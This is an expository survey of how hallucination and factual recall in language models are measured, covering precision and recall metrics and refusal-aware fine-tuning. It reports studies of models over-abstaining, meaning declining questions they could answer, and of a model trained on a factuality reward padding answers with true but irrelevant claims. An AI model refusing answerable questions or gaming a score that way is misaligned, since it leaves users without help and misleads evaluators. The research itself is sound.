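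The size of the tradeoff also depends on how researchers measure breadth. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) finds that validity and breadth are compatible when density is averaged from the start of a fixed ordering. A local measure instead looks for gaps anywhere in the ordering. Under that measure, some collections of languages have no eventually valid generator that avoids leaving arbitrarily large stretches almost empty. Deadlines also affect the tradeoff. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) requires the algorithm to name strings by a deadline and finds strong impossibility results for error-free generation, but allowing a sparse set of errors makes breadth possible.

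Tolerating errors doesn't always increase breadth, however. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a collection in which an algorithm can avoid all errors but covers only a negligible share of the language, and can't cover more at any error rate. This is like a filter whose breadth doesn't increase when its cut-off is lowered.

### From idealized languages to assistants

Breadth in these theorems measures how much of a whole language a generator eventually covers, which is different from informativeness. A person asking about Amelia Earhart wants one good answer, and an assistant that gave everyone the same accurate and complete biography would have perfect factual recall despite mode collapse. The theorems better fit open-ended requests, such as for a list of possible diagnoses, where leaving out unusual but valid answers harms the user.

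Another large difference from practice is the lack of feedback, since developers tell their models about errors through human ratings and automatic checks. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2018 algorithm by Steve Hanneke and others that asks a judge, such as a person, whether its outputs are valid, and learns to minimize hallucinations from a reasonable amount of data. The algorithm needs an impractical amount of computation, but it shows that the difficulty comes partly from learning only from correct examples.

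The singleton bound is closer to real systems because it describes how developers train base models, but it doesn't predict the error rate of a finished assistant because its assumptions exclude later training and web search. Even for base models, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the weights linking hallucination to single-appearance facts and miscalibration varied widely with the model and the data, so they treat the relationship as qualitative. For assistants, the bound is most useful as a guide to where to expect errors. Facts that appear rarely in the training data should be the least reliable, and a cautious model will probably leave out more about them than about well-known subjects.

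The filter formula does not depend on any of these assumptions and applies to any assistant that deletes claims from a draft. But, as with over-abstention, an evaluator needs to see what the system would have output without the filter.

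## How long answers are scored for precision and recall

The filter formula requires a count of true and false claims, and most evaluators now get that count for long answers in three steps. A language model splits the answer into claims, a search finds evidence for each claim, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) calls this "decompose-search-verify" method dominant. Precision can be calculated directly from these decisions, but researchers disagree about how to score recall.

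### Claims, evidence and verdicts

The first step is deciding what counts as one claim. Suppose an answer states that Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in California in 1995 (it was 1993). An extractor that looks for single pieces of information might produce three claims, about the founder, the place and the year. Two of them would pass, so the sentence's precision would be 67%. An extractor that keeps an event together with its details produces one claim, which fails, so the precision is 0%. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses the second approach in its automatic scorer of the same name, partly because some statements lose their meaning when split.

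Extractors also differ in which statements they check. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, an earlier scorer, extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". It also produced four overlapping claims about one museum, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Trivial claims raise precision, while opinions and personal stories lower it because no source can confirm them. VeriScore extracts only claims that a reliable source could verify. In 360 comparisons, annotators preferred SAFE's list only 26 times, but they had been told to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was designed to produce.

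In the second step, VeriScore enters each claim into Google and keeps the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results. In the third, a model marks the claim as supported only if the results back every part of it. When people did this step by hand for 320 claims, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for only 2.8%. The search results were inconclusive for the rest, so Song and colleagues merged contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category. For example, VeriScore marked as unsupported the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, because no snippet mentioned both the era and stuffed tigers. The claim may still be true. If an answer has a precision of 60%, some of the other 40% of its claims may be true as well.

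The verdict on a claim also depends on the model that judges it, the model's instructions and the evidence. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) gave several scorers the same claims and Wikipedia passages for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Human annotators had found support for 62% of the claims. When Llama 3.1 70B judged them, precision was 59% with FActScore's instructions and 38% with VeriScore's stricter ones. On questions from a Reddit history forum, FActScore's instructions gave a precision of 69% with evidence from Wikipedia and 82% with evidence from Google. Such choices can also change which mitigation method looks best, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026).

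### FActScore: precision alone

In 2023 Min and colleagues first had people score the biographies for FActScore, at about $4 each. InstructGPT drafted a list of claims, one group of annotators corrected it, and another labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, unsupported or irrelevant. Irrelevant claims counted against the model. They then automated the scoring by retrieving Wikipedia passages and asking a language model whether each claim was true or false. The best automatic versions were less reliable on individual claims, but came within two percentage points of the human score for a whole system because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

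FActScore measures only precision, so it can give similar scores to models that provide very different amounts of information. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had comparable precision, but GPT-4 wrote 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT wrote 37. The open models Alpaca and Vicuna also scored about the same at equal size, but Alpaca wrote about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna wrote about 51. Min and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims next to the score.

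An accurate answer can leave out something important. For example, a short biography of Mary I of England might describe how she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen. FActScore gives this answer high precision. It also gives every claim the same weight, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates this assumption.

### SAFE, VeriScore and F1@K

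In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which adapted FActScore to topics beyond biography and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. They also introduced F1@K, which adds a simple form of recall. The evaluator chooses a number K, and an answer with K supported claims has full recall. If S is the number of supported claims,

recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of this recall and precision.

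VeriScore kept the formula but set K separately for each kind of question, to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test. K ranged from 11 for prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT to 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts that call for several paragraphs. Because K depends on which models are tested, adding models whose answers contain more claims can raise K and lower the other models' recall, even though their answers have not changed.

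*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses F1@K because listing every fact that an open-ended answer should contain is infeasible. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model and sets K to the median number of supported claims, whereas VeriScore originally counted all extracted claims. If about half the claims are unsupported, the newer definition roughly halves K and makes full recall much easier to reach. VeriScore results from different papers may therefore not be comparable. Other work, including *VeriFastScore* (2025), has made VeriScore faster.

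### Why K matters

Suppose 12 of an answer's 28 claims are supported. Its precision is 12/28, or 0.43. If K is 20, recall is 0.60 and F1@K is 0.50. If K is 10, recall is 1 and F1@K is 0.60. The table compares this answer with a shorter one and a padded version that adds eight easy true claims.

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1 at K = 20 | F1 at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 12 of 28 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
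| Short | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Long, padded | 20 of 36 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The long answer scores higher than the short one at K = 20 but lower at K = 10, so a mitigation method that turned the long answer into the short one would look harmful at K = 20 and helpful at K = 10. The padded answer scores highest in both columns, even if its eight extra claims don't interest the reader.

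The formula also implies an answer threshold for each claim. As long as an answer has fewer than K supported claims, F1@K simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (n + K)

where n is the total number of claims. Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its probability of being supported is more than half the current F1@K. For the long answer at K = 20, the threshold is only 25%. If the model adds four claims and just one is supported, it has 13 supported claims out of 32, and the score is still 0.50. A filter that deleted every claim with less than a 50% chance of being true could therefore lower F1@K, although most readers would probably welcome the deletions. Once an answer has K supported claims, the threshold rises to roughly the answer's own precision.

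Under F1@K, a refusal scores zero, so any answer with one supported claim scores higher than "I don't know". Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours longer outputs. In their results, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 16 sentences per response and averaged a VeriScore of 56.0, while the November version wrote about 9 and scored 43.5. They attribute the lower score to the shorter responses, which reduced recall. They also call it debatable whether longer responses should always be preferred, since later claims in a long response tend to be less accurate.

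### Reporting the number of supported claims

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) drop K and report precision and the number of supported claims, which they call the detail level. They argue that one median for a whole dataset doesn't show how many claims a complete answer to a particular question needs, and describe K as "semi-arbitrary". They also object that recall at K can exceed 1. That is true of the plain ratio S/K, but the published formula caps recall at 1.

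Reporting precision and recall separately lets readers decide how much precision they would give up for more detail. For example, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the reasoning model QwQ-32B had lower precision than Qwen 2.5 32B, its counterpart without extended reasoning (38.3% against 51.4%), but produced more supported claims (27.3 against 21.9). DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both measures. F1 scores alone would not show that the first comparison involves a tradeoff and the second does not.

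Padding an answer with correct but irrelevant facts still raises its count of supported claims. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" wrote that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored high on both precision and detail but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

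The same team then measured the problem by training Llama 3.1 8B with different rewards and averaging results over six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged each trained model's answers against the original model's. A win rate below 50% means GPT-4o usually preferred the original's answers.

| Reward during training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
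| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model trained for precision and detail scored best on both but had the worst win rate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that it had added general statements to its answers that were correct but less relevant to the question. The relevance reward, given by a model that compared each answer with a reference answer, fixed most of this but lowered precision by 6.4 points. They did not ask people to check the answers, so the win rates reflect only GPT-4o's preferences.

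### Comparing an answer with reference facts

To find what is missing from Mary I's biography, an evaluator needs a list of facts that the answer should contain, because neither K nor a count of supported claims shows which facts were left out. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) take this list from source texts that they assume cover all the key information.

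One study compared three ways to find facts missing from a response. The first splits the sources and the response into claims and checks which facts in the sources are implied by claims in the response. The second turns the texts into questions, answers each question from the sources and from the response, and compares the results. The third gives a language model the sources and the response together and asks what is missing. This last method was the simplest and was surprisingly effective, but it was less robust, and its output was less detailed and harder to interpret.

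Checking for implication makes recall sensitive to specificity. "Born on 24 July 1897" implies "born in July 1897", but not the reverse. If the sources give the full date, an answer with only the month and year has high precision but loses recall. Recall based on K gives a vague claim and a specific one equal credit, as long as both are supported.

### Matching facts in LongRecall

Even with a good list, it can be hard to tell whether an answer contains a given fact. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives the example of a question about influential European film directors. The reference answer names Federico Fellini, but the generated answer calls him "Il Maestro", so a search for his name finds nothing. The reference also names Ingmar Bergman, and the generated answer mentions Bergman's son, which a search for "Bergman" would wrongly count as a match.

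LongRecall deals with these cases in three stages:

1. It splits the reference and the generated answer into self-contained facts of similar size, replacing pronouns with names.
2. For each reference fact, it picks out the few generated facts most likely to match, first by similar wording and, if that fails, by similar meaning.
3. A language model checks whether any of these candidates, alone or together, imply the reference fact. If none do after both searches, the fact counts as missing.

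Ardestani and colleagues tested the method on QAMPARI and RoMQA, whose answers are lists, and on ExpertQA, whose answers are paragraphs on specialist subjects. The figures below are F1 scores for the matches each method found on a sample with the natural mix of easy and hard cases.

| Matching method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| One long prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
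| LongRecall, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

With the single long prompt, the model often matched a reference fact to that same fact instead of to something in the answer. LongRecall did better with the same model, but even its best F1 on ExpertQA was 0.55, so a recall score for specialist prose may be very inaccurate.

The correct matches came from another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which Ardestani and colleagues chose after comparing it with their own judgements on 80 pairs of facts from each of two datasets. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.87 on QAMPARI and 0.82 on ExpertQA (1 is perfect agreement). People were more lenient than the models in most disagreements. For instance, they accepted a correct description of the town of Pittston that left out its county, while the models rejected it. LongRecall also takes its reference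 answers from existing datasets, so it doesn't help an evaluator decide which facts belong on the list.

### Weighting facts by importance

Jafari and colleagues build the list of facts automatically from documents retrieved from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google for LongFact. They extract the facts passage by passage using VeriScore's method, group near-duplicates and keep one fact from each group. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. A fact's importance is the weighted sum of these two ratings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

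An evaluator can use importance to decide which facts to keep on the list, to weight them, or both. Suppose a list has one fact rated 5 for both relevance and salience, and two facts each rated 3 for relevance and 2 for salience. If relevance and salience count equally, the facts' importance scores are 2, 0.75 and 0.75. An answer that includes only the first fact has an ordinary recall of 1/3 and a weighted recall of 2/3.5, or 0.57.

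Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 183 biographies, 200 LongFact prompts and 200 prompts from LongForm, a collection based on web documents and Wikipedia. The table gives precision, then recall, as percentages, with every reference fact weighted equally.

| Model | Biographies | LongFact | LongForm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 / 5.0 | 35.9 / 30.3 | 22.7 / 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 / 9.9 | 34.4 / 31.8 | 27.7 / 8.5 |
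| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3 / 3.0 | 36.5 / 34.7 | 20.1 / 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 / 4.8 | 35.5 / 37.9 | 20.7 / 6.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3 / 9.1 | 38.6 / 42.6 | 33.4 / 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 / 10.9 | 28.6 / 44.4 | 24.5 / 8.3 |

The paper concludes that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. This holds for every model on biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six had higher recall than precision. The models were small or several generations old when the paper appeared in April 2026, so the gap may differ for current ones.

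The precision figures look implausibly low next to the 58.3% that ChatGPT scored on biographies in 2023. This is probably because Jafari and colleagues check all the claims against a few documents retrieved for the whole question, so a true claim that those documents don't mention counts as unsupported. VeriScore runs a new search for every claim. The figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often the models are wrong.

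Answer length explained only part of the differences between models. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 8.1 claims for every reference fact and had the highest recall and the lowest precision. GPT-4o-mini wrote 5.2, with nearly the same recall and the highest precision. Models included a larger share of the few most important facts than of the full list, so unweighted recall may exaggerate how much an ordinary reader would miss.

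### Checklists that penalize contradictions

Other benchmarks define completeness differently. Jafari and colleagues describe ICAT, which measures how many of a question's subtopics an answer covers, and VeriFact, which checks for missing facts using the prompt and the response. GAMUT, the benchmark in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics*, uses checklists that a model drafted and human annotators verified against web sources. It has 1,813 questions that a smart-glasses wearer might ask about something in view, such as how a dish is made.

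GAMUT allows for questions with many acceptable answers. For example, if seven dishes would be good examples for a question, the main check is whether the answer names at least two, and each dish named earns a smaller amount of extra credit. Other checks cover the order of steps in a process and relationships between things. Each check has one of three levels of importance, weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

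For each check, a language model decides whether the answer meets it, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks with each verdict, the score for one level is

(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

Suppose an answer meets three of five checks, partly meets a fourth and omits the fact needed for the fifth. It scores 3.5/5, or 0.70. Including that fact would raise the score to 0.90 if the fact is right, but lower it to 1.5/6, or 0.25, if it is wrong. Including it therefore raises the expected score only if the model's confidence in the fact is at least 69%, compared with 25% in the F1@K example.

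Claims outside the checklist don't affect the score, so an answer can include invented details there without losing points. A developer who wants to catch those details still needs to measure precision. The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. The same model drafted the questions and checklists, which may have helped it, although annotators revised both.

### What each measure rewards

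| Measure | An easy way to raise it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Make fewer and safer claims, or decline hard prompts | Missing facts |
| F1@K | Add well-known true claims until there are K | Which facts are missing, and whether the added ones are relevant |
| Number of supported claims | Add true claims of any kind | Relevance, and false claims unless precision is reported too |
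| Recall against reference facts | Include everything the sources are likely to mention | False or irrelevant additions, and true facts the sources lack |
| GAMUT score | Cover the expected points and leave out doubtful ones | False claims that no check covers |

A model can raise its precision by padding an answer with safe trivia or by making fewer claims. Neither strategy raises recall against reference facts, so reporting recall alongside precision makes both less effective. Trivia still helps somewhat, because true but irrelevant claims raise precision. Checking each claim for relevance would prevent this, provided the check doesn't also discard useful claims, as Song and colleagues found SAFE's check sometimes did.

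None of these measures depends on who is asking. A parent and a pharmacist might ask the same question about a child's medicine, the parent to find out whether a missed dose matters and the pharmacist to check for interactions. An evaluator would compare both answers with the same list of facts. The importance ratings also depend only on the question and the documents retrieved for it, so a fact that the parent or the pharmacist urgently needs can have a low weight.

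## Fine-tuning experiments that teach models to refuse

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Ordinary question-and-answer examples always contain an answer, so the model practises answering whether or not it knows the facts. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, attributed hallucination to this practice and proposed refusal-aware tuning, which in its simplest form has four steps:

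1. Ask the untuned model each training question, once or several times.
2. Compare its replies with the correct answer.
3. Keep the answer if the model got the question right, and replace it with "I don't know" if the model got it wrong.
4. Fine-tune the model on the relabelled questions.

The labels depend on the model, so the same question may have the label "I don't know" for a small model and an ordinary answer for a large one.

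### The first experiments

Zhang and colleagues asked each question once. Their main version keeps the correct answer in every example and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. A variant replaces the answer with a phrase such as "The answer is unknown", as in step 3. They calculated accuracy only over the questions the model answered, but they also published the variant's answer rates, which are enough to work out how many correct answers it lost. The table gives results per 100 questions for LLaMA-7B, an early open model. ParaRel is a set of short factual questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. The "new topics" rows use subjects absent from the training questions.

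| Test | Answered | Right | Wrong | Right after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same topics | 44.1 | 37.9 | 6.2 | 63.7 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 28.1 | 19.5 | 8.6 | 43.4 |
| MMLU, same topics | 9.6 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 33.3 |
| MMLU, new topics | 13.0 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 38.6 |

On ParaRel's familiar topics, a model trained with refusal-aware tuning gave 30 fewer wrong answers and 26 fewer right answers than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU, the refusal-aware model declined to answer about nine in ten questions.

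Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, measured over-abstention directly. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama-2-7b-chat and labelled a question known only if all ten were correct. By this rule, the model knew 45.05% of the 11,313 test questions. After fine-tuning, it answered 28.57% of the test questions correctly and 6.00% incorrectly. It refused the rest, which were 46.19% labelled unknown and 19.24% labelled known, so it refused about 43% of the questions it had previously answered correctly all ten times.

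They recovered many of these answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. In these pairs, a correct answer ranked above "I don't know" when the model knew the answer, and "I don't know" ranked above a wrong answer when it didn't. Their main score, the truthful rate, counts both correct answers and refusals of unknown questions. The last row of this table shows what a model that declined every question would score.

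| Method | TriviaQA: right answers | TriviaQA: unknown questions declined | TriviaQA: truthful rate | Natural Questions: truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 66.5% |
| Always declining | 0% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 75.4% |

Llama-2-7b-chat could correctly answer so few questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, that declining every one would have given a higher truthful rate than any method Cheng and colleagues tried. The best of those methods scored 72.3%. A model can therefore have a high truthful rate on hard questions while answering almost none of them.

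*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing the model with itself before tuning. The over-conservativeness score is the share of questions the model used to get right that it now declines. The prudence score covers the questions it used to get wrong or decline, excluding any it now gets right, and is the share of these that it now declines. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. For example, if a model got 60 questions right and 40 wrong before tuning, and now declines 15 of the 60 and 30 of the 40 and gets the other 10 wrong, its over-conservativeness is 0.25, its prudence 0.75 and its honesty 0.75. Models that always decline and models that never decline both get an honesty score of 0.5.

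Yang and colleagues tuned Llama 2 chat models on 8,000 TriviaQA questions and compared several ways of writing the labels. One adds a confidence statement before each known answer, such as "I'm about 90% confident". Another makes a separate example from each sampled answer, so a question the model gets right nine times in ten produces nine examples with the answer and one with "I don't know". These examples carry more information about the model's uncertainty than a single label.

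The models in these experiments are obsolete. In later versions of the method, researchers choose the training questions more carefully or replace fixed labels with rewards for abstaining.

### Similar questions with opposite labels

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) traces over-abstention to two kinds of conflict in the labels. The first arises when a cut-off divides questions by how often the model answers them correctly. Suppose a model names the capital of Benin correctly in five attempts out of ten and the capital of Togo in four, and the cut-off is five. The model is then trained to answer the question about Benin and decline the one about Togo, although it represents the two almost identically. Training on both can teach it to decline similar questions in general.

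Zhu and colleagues measured this conflict by counting the "I don't know" questions whose internal representations in the model were very close to that of a known question. Such pairs were common across several models and datasets when correctness alone decided the labels.

Their solution also uses certainty, which for open-ended questions they measure by how similar the model's ten answers are to one another. They keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest, and discard the rest. This greatly reduced the number of conflicting neighbours. But it also discards the questions the model consistently gets wrong, because those have high certainty. The tuned model therefore gets little training in refusing questions that elicit popular misconceptions, and a confidence filter misses these questions too.

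### Labels that go out of date during tuning

The second conflict arises because the labels describe the model before tuning, and tuning changes what it can answer. Zhu and colleagues tested this with "rehearsal training". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct only on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then retested it on all the questions. Correctness, the probability the model gives to the right option, rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had started below 0.5. These increases may be small and do not necessarily turn wrong answers into right ones.

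The R-Tuning results suggest that over-abstention can be large. On ParaRel questions about familiar topics, LLaMA-7B got 37.8% right before tuning and 63.7% right after ordinary fine-tuning. The refusal-tuned model answered only 44.1% of the questions, so it must have declined at least 19 in 100 that the ordinarily tuned model got right. It declined only about 6 in 100 that it should have answered when judged against the untuned model. The measured amount of over-abstention therefore depends heavily on which version of the model is used for comparison.

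To correct the labels, Zhu and colleagues' method, CRaFT, removes from the "I don't know" set every question on which the model's correctness rose during the rehearsal. It then selects among the remaining questions by certainty and fine-tunes the original model. They report less over-abstention and better overall performance, measured by a single score combining reliability and helpfulness, on both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. A later method from Zhu and co-authors selects and weights examples by their gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's parameters.

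Zhu and colleagues also describe the results of Cheng and colleagues as a fall in accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57%, but the first figure is the share of questions the untuned model got right in all ten of ten attempts. The untuned model also got some of the other questions right some of the time, so it would probably have scored higher on a single attempt, and the real loss in accuracy was probably larger.

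### "Unknown" as a cue

A model may also learn when to refuse without learning to judge what it knows. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of this by training Llama 2 on labels made for other models. With labels from Baichuan2, it answered only 8.9% of questions correctly and declined 36.4% that it knew. This suggests that labels need to match the model's own knowledge, but the Baichuan2 labels also contained more "I don't know" answers, which alone could have caused the extra refusals.

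Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a cue in commercial models in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, and a revised version of the paper covers models from 2026. They used logic problems from two datasets, FLD and FOLIO, which ask whether a conclusion is true or false given some premises. They tested the models on 500 problems from each dataset, half true and half false, with and without "Unknown" as a third option.

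| Model | Dataset | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

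On average, the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the answerable problems, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Ling and colleagues call this abstention inflation. When they removed the "Unknown" option and retested the models on the problems they had abstained from, the models answered about 66% correctly. When prompted to explain their abstentions, the models attributed them to the problem rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time.

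The option's wording and position made little difference. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Ling and colleagues attribute much of the effect to instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on example requests with good replies. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 at four sizes. For each size they calculated an "abstention tax", the rise in abstention on answerable problems divided by the rise in accuracy. For the two smallest models on FLD the tax was between 0.8 and 1.5, so each point of accuracy gained came with about one point of unnecessary abstention. It fell towards zero for the two largest. They hypothesize that training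 does not distinguish between examples of abstaining because a problem has no answer and examples of abstaining because it is hard, but they did not test this by varying the training examples.

They conclude that the prompt itself can cause a model to abstain, and that developers shouldn't treat abstention as a reliable sign of uncertainty. This is convincing for applications that offer an "Unknown" button on true-or-false questions, but three features of the results weaken the broader claim.

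- An accuracy of 66% on a question with two possible answers is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. If the models either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew only about 32% of the problems they abandoned, as Ling and colleagues calculate.
- The abstentions were selective. The models were right on about 91% of the problems they still answered. Offering "Unknown" removed about 14.7 wrong answers per 100 problems along with the 19.8 right ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer costs more than about 1.35 times what a right one earns. The test did not state a penalty.
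- In the full FLD and FOLIO datasets, "Unknown" is the correct answer when the premises settle nothing. A model that fails to find a long proof may wrongly conclude that there isn't one, which is a reasoning error. That would explain why the models blamed the problem, and why they abstained more often when the proof was longer.

Ling and colleagues also tried to show that the models work out the right answer and then override it. A separate program that extracted conclusions from the models' written reasoning failed to find the right answer in 34.4% of cases without "Unknown" and 37.0% with it, a much smaller change than the fall in accuracy. On the abandoned problems, though, the reasoning pointed to the right answer 40.6% of the time and the wrong one 37.4%, a difference they acknowledge is indistinguishable from chance.

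### Models that fail to abstain

AbstentionBench, by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, tests the opposite error, in which a model answers a question it should decline. Its questions include ones with no documented answer, a false premise or missing context. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite it in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* as evidence that modern models still abstain poorly on many kinds of unanswerable question. According to Ling and colleagues, AbstentionBench also found that fine-tuning reduced abstention performance by 24%.

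These findings are compatible with abstention inflation, and the same model can both answer questions it should decline and decline questions it could answer. When Ling and colleagues added 600 problems whose correct answer was "Unknown", the models chose it for 85.1% of them. They missed the other 15% or so, and also declined 34.5% of the problems they could have answered. A benchmark made only of unanswerable questions would miss this second error. The format matters as well, since the models in Ling's test could select "Unknown", whereas someone who asks a chat assistant a question with a false premise usually doesn't offer that option.

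### Whether abstention transfers to new subjects

Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to tasks outside the training set. Their main evidence comes from models tuned on five datasets at once. On HaluEval, which was not in the training data, these models were better than ordinarily tuned ones at giving their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. That comparison uses no confidence cut-off, so it doesn't show how many questions the models would decline. LLaMA-7B tuned with the "sure" and "unsure" labels also refused 95% to 99% of the questions in three unanswerable sets, which included questions such as why mice can catch cats, compared with 18% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. But unanswerable questions can't be used to measure over-abstention, and the replacement variant, which refused even more of them, also declined 72% of the answerable ParaRel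 questions on new topics.

The ParaRel test measures both refusals and wrong answers. It allows a fair comparison between training topics and new ones because the untuned model found the new topics only slightly harder (34.4% right against 37.8%). After refusal tuning, coverage was 44% on the training topics but 28% on the new ones, and risk was 14% and 30% respectively. The model declined more questions on the new topics and was still wrong more often on those it answered, so its ability to distinguish what it knew from what it didn't had transferred poorly. On MMLU, both measures were slightly better on new topics, but coverage was very low on both sets of topics.

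Cheng and colleagues had more success moving from TriviaQA to Natural Questions. On Natural Questions, the fine-tuned model correctly answered 15.9% of questions, compared with the 24.65% it knew, and this ratio was roughly the same as on TriviaQA. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, so the shift between them was small. The fine-tuned model also declined 98% of questions about invented entities, but the untuned model already declined 92% when prompted to say "I don't know" if it didn't know.

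More recently, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with between one and seven billion parameters, rewriting the replies in 2.5% of the training examples as abstentions. They chose these examples by estimating which ones most affected the model's replies to two kinds of question, those with no known answer and those with a false premise. Abstention rose most on these two kinds, and much less on subjective questions or ones lacking context. They found no substantial evidence of systematic losses in precision or general ability. The narrow rise in abstention is useful to developers who want to avoid over-abstention, but it also suggests that training a model to decline one kind of question does little to make it decline others. A 2024 study by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues cite, likewise found that abstention learned through instruction tuning does not carry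 over well to other subjects.

### Different definitions of "known"

Every refusal-aware method needs a rule for deciding which questions the model can answer, and each paper uses its own. The rule has to classify, for example, a question that the model answers correctly in six attempts out of ten.

| Method | Rule for "known" | Label for this question |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | The one sampled answer is right | Known, with a 60% chance |
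| Cheng and colleagues | All ten answers are right | Unknown |
| Yang and colleagues, single label | The share of right answers reaches a chosen cut-off | Depends on the cut-off |
| Yang and colleagues, one label per sample | Each answer gets its own label | Six examples with the answer and four with "I don't know" |
| CRaFT | Correctness reaches a chosen cut-off, then certainty decides which questions stay | Known, unknown or discarded |

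If a tuned model declines this question, Cheng and colleagues count the refusal as a success, but R-Tuning's rule would usually count it as a lost answer. The published over-abstention rates therefore can't be used to rank the methods.

A strict rule also favors caution. If ten answers are independent, a question that the model gets right 90% of the time passes the ten-out-of-ten test only about 35% of the time. A question needs a success rate of about 93% to have an even chance of passing, which is the break-even rate for answering if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses about 14. A user who cares less about errors would want the model to answer many questions that this training set teaches it to decline. Grading mistakes also make the model more cautious. Cheng and colleagues checked answers by looking for the expected words, which agrees with human graders about 90%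 of the time on TriviaQA, and one unexpected phrasing among ten right answers is enough to make a question "unknown".

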